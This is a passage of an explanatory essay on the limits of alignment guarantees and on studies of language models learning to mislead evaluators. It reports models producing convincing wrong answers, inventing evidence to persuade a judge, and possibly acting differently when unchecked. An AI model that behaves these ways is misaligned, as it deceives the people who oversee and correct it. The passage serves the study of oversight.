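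A situation can be low-stakes and still unsafe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. If people cannot tell what each piece does, AI systems could make that world much worse without making a single disastrous decision.

In its alignment agenda, UK AISI accepts a small failure rate and tries to build a wider argument around it. It seeks *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that training will give a system some property, such as honesty, if there is enough good human data, training time and network capacity. Such guarantees in learning theory usually hold for a fraction 1 − ε of cases. To apply one to a model trained through debate, a developer would have to defend four claims: that the model learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers, that the model will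 behave similarly in use, and that being correct most of the time is safe enough.

The last of these claims fails when a single mistake could be disastrous. It can also fail when many steps depend on each other. If ε = 0.001 and errors are independent, a task that needs 1,000 correct steps succeeds only 37% of the time. UK AISI suggests combining many outputs so that no single one decides what happens. As with repeated questions to a labeler, this helps only if the errors are independent. If they are, the majority of three yes-or-no answers is wrong about three times in a million, compared with 1,000 times in a million for a single answer.

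UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists other possible repairs as open problems. One is to limit what a system can do when it fails. Another is to run something like online training on actions the system is considering, before it carries them out. A system could also decline to act when it is unsure, although its developers would learn less about the difficult cases. None of these proposals comes with a proof that covers single errors.

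### The labeler's mistakes do not depend on the learner

The theory treats the weak labeler as a fixed source of labels that the learner can't influence. A resident who misreads a certain image today would misread it tomorrow, so expert labels that show where the resident goes wrong stay useful. But a language model writes the answers that people judge. If it learns to write wrong answers that look right, the labelers' error rate increases during training.

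Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The training reward came from a reward model in two question-answering settings, and for programs it depended on passing the two simplest tests of each program. After training, the evaluators approved more of the models' work, but it was correct hardly more often.

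| Task and training reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the evaluators spent slightly more time on them than before.

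*Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts serious doubt on these results. They found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models did not see the passages at all. A model can learn little except how to sound right when it cannot find the right answer and its reward comes from a judge that cannot recognize it. When Chandna and colleagues removed these flaws in the setting with the general reward model and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

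They repeated only that setting and did not run a new study with people. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how strongly the experiment shows it. The effect is therefore probably much smaller in typical training, where models have the information they need, than the table shows. The experiment may still resemble tasks that are too hard for both the model and its judges.

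More recently, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to persuade and found a clearer effect. It used records of historical criminal trials from London. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror, and the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far it moved the juror toward conviction. When the juror started out doubtful, training raised the average shift in the juror's estimated probability of conviction from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. The number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six.

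Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, also went with larger shifts, and nothing in the reward distinguished them from invention. The prosecutor model did not always recognize its own inventions, and later versions were worse at identifying false claims when Wei and colleagues asked about them separately. Training the model to detect inventions did not reliably make it more honest. The best compromise combined advice on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest strategies. The juror was a language model that also counted the inventions, so the exact figures may not hold for human jurors.

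AI can persuade people too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In conversations about policy, AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, chose the issues and prepared in advance. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6% of the bonus.

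The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. The persuasiveness of a group of speakers depended more closely on how many claims it made than on how many of them were accurate. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had already found that training models to be more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

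These participants gave opinions on policy and did not check anyone's work, so the experiments are better evidence of how AI can influence an audience than of how it affects a careful labeler. The effect also mostly faded, from a shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. However, this fading does little to protect training, because labelers usually give their judgment straight away.

If a model's training makes labelers less accurate, old expert labels become misleading. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, and reviewers approve all of these plus 30% of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is 65%. If training then leads reviewers to approve 48% of the wrong programs, without making any more programs correct, approval rises to 74%. A developer who still assumes the old figure of 30% will calculate that 63% of the programs are now correct and conclude that training worked.

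Fresh expert labels on the current model's programs would correct this mistake, but the developer needs new ones each time the model changes substantially. Developers can also try to weaken the model's influence on the labeler. Liang and colleagues do this by delaying ratings so that people judge the outcome instead of the promise. Limiting the length of the model's arguments to reviewers might also help, since AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write short messages slowly, but the experiments did not test this. An expert who can also be persuaded needs the same protection, because the theory treats that expert's labels as correct.

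### The learner behaves the same when nobody checks

Random checks are evidence about unchecked cases only if the learner treats checked and unchecked cases alike. If it has aims other than giving the right answer, its error rate on checked cases does not limit its error rate on the rest.

This also matters for 1 − ε guarantees. Learning theory treats the failures as random, but UK AISI notes that in the worst case for safety, a model could control where they occur. A small ε would then give no reassurance, even if the system had passed millions of checks.

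No method of choosing questions fixes this, because they all rely on the model's answers. UK AISI therefore wants to combine guarantees with evidence from inside the model. It also proposes tests in which one team deliberately trains a bad goal into a model and another team applies an alignment method without knowing what the first team did. Researchers then measure how much of the bad behavior remains.

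Success in such a test may not carry over to problems that nobody planted. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had recognized flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the models from their own experiment, which had learned misleading habits during training.
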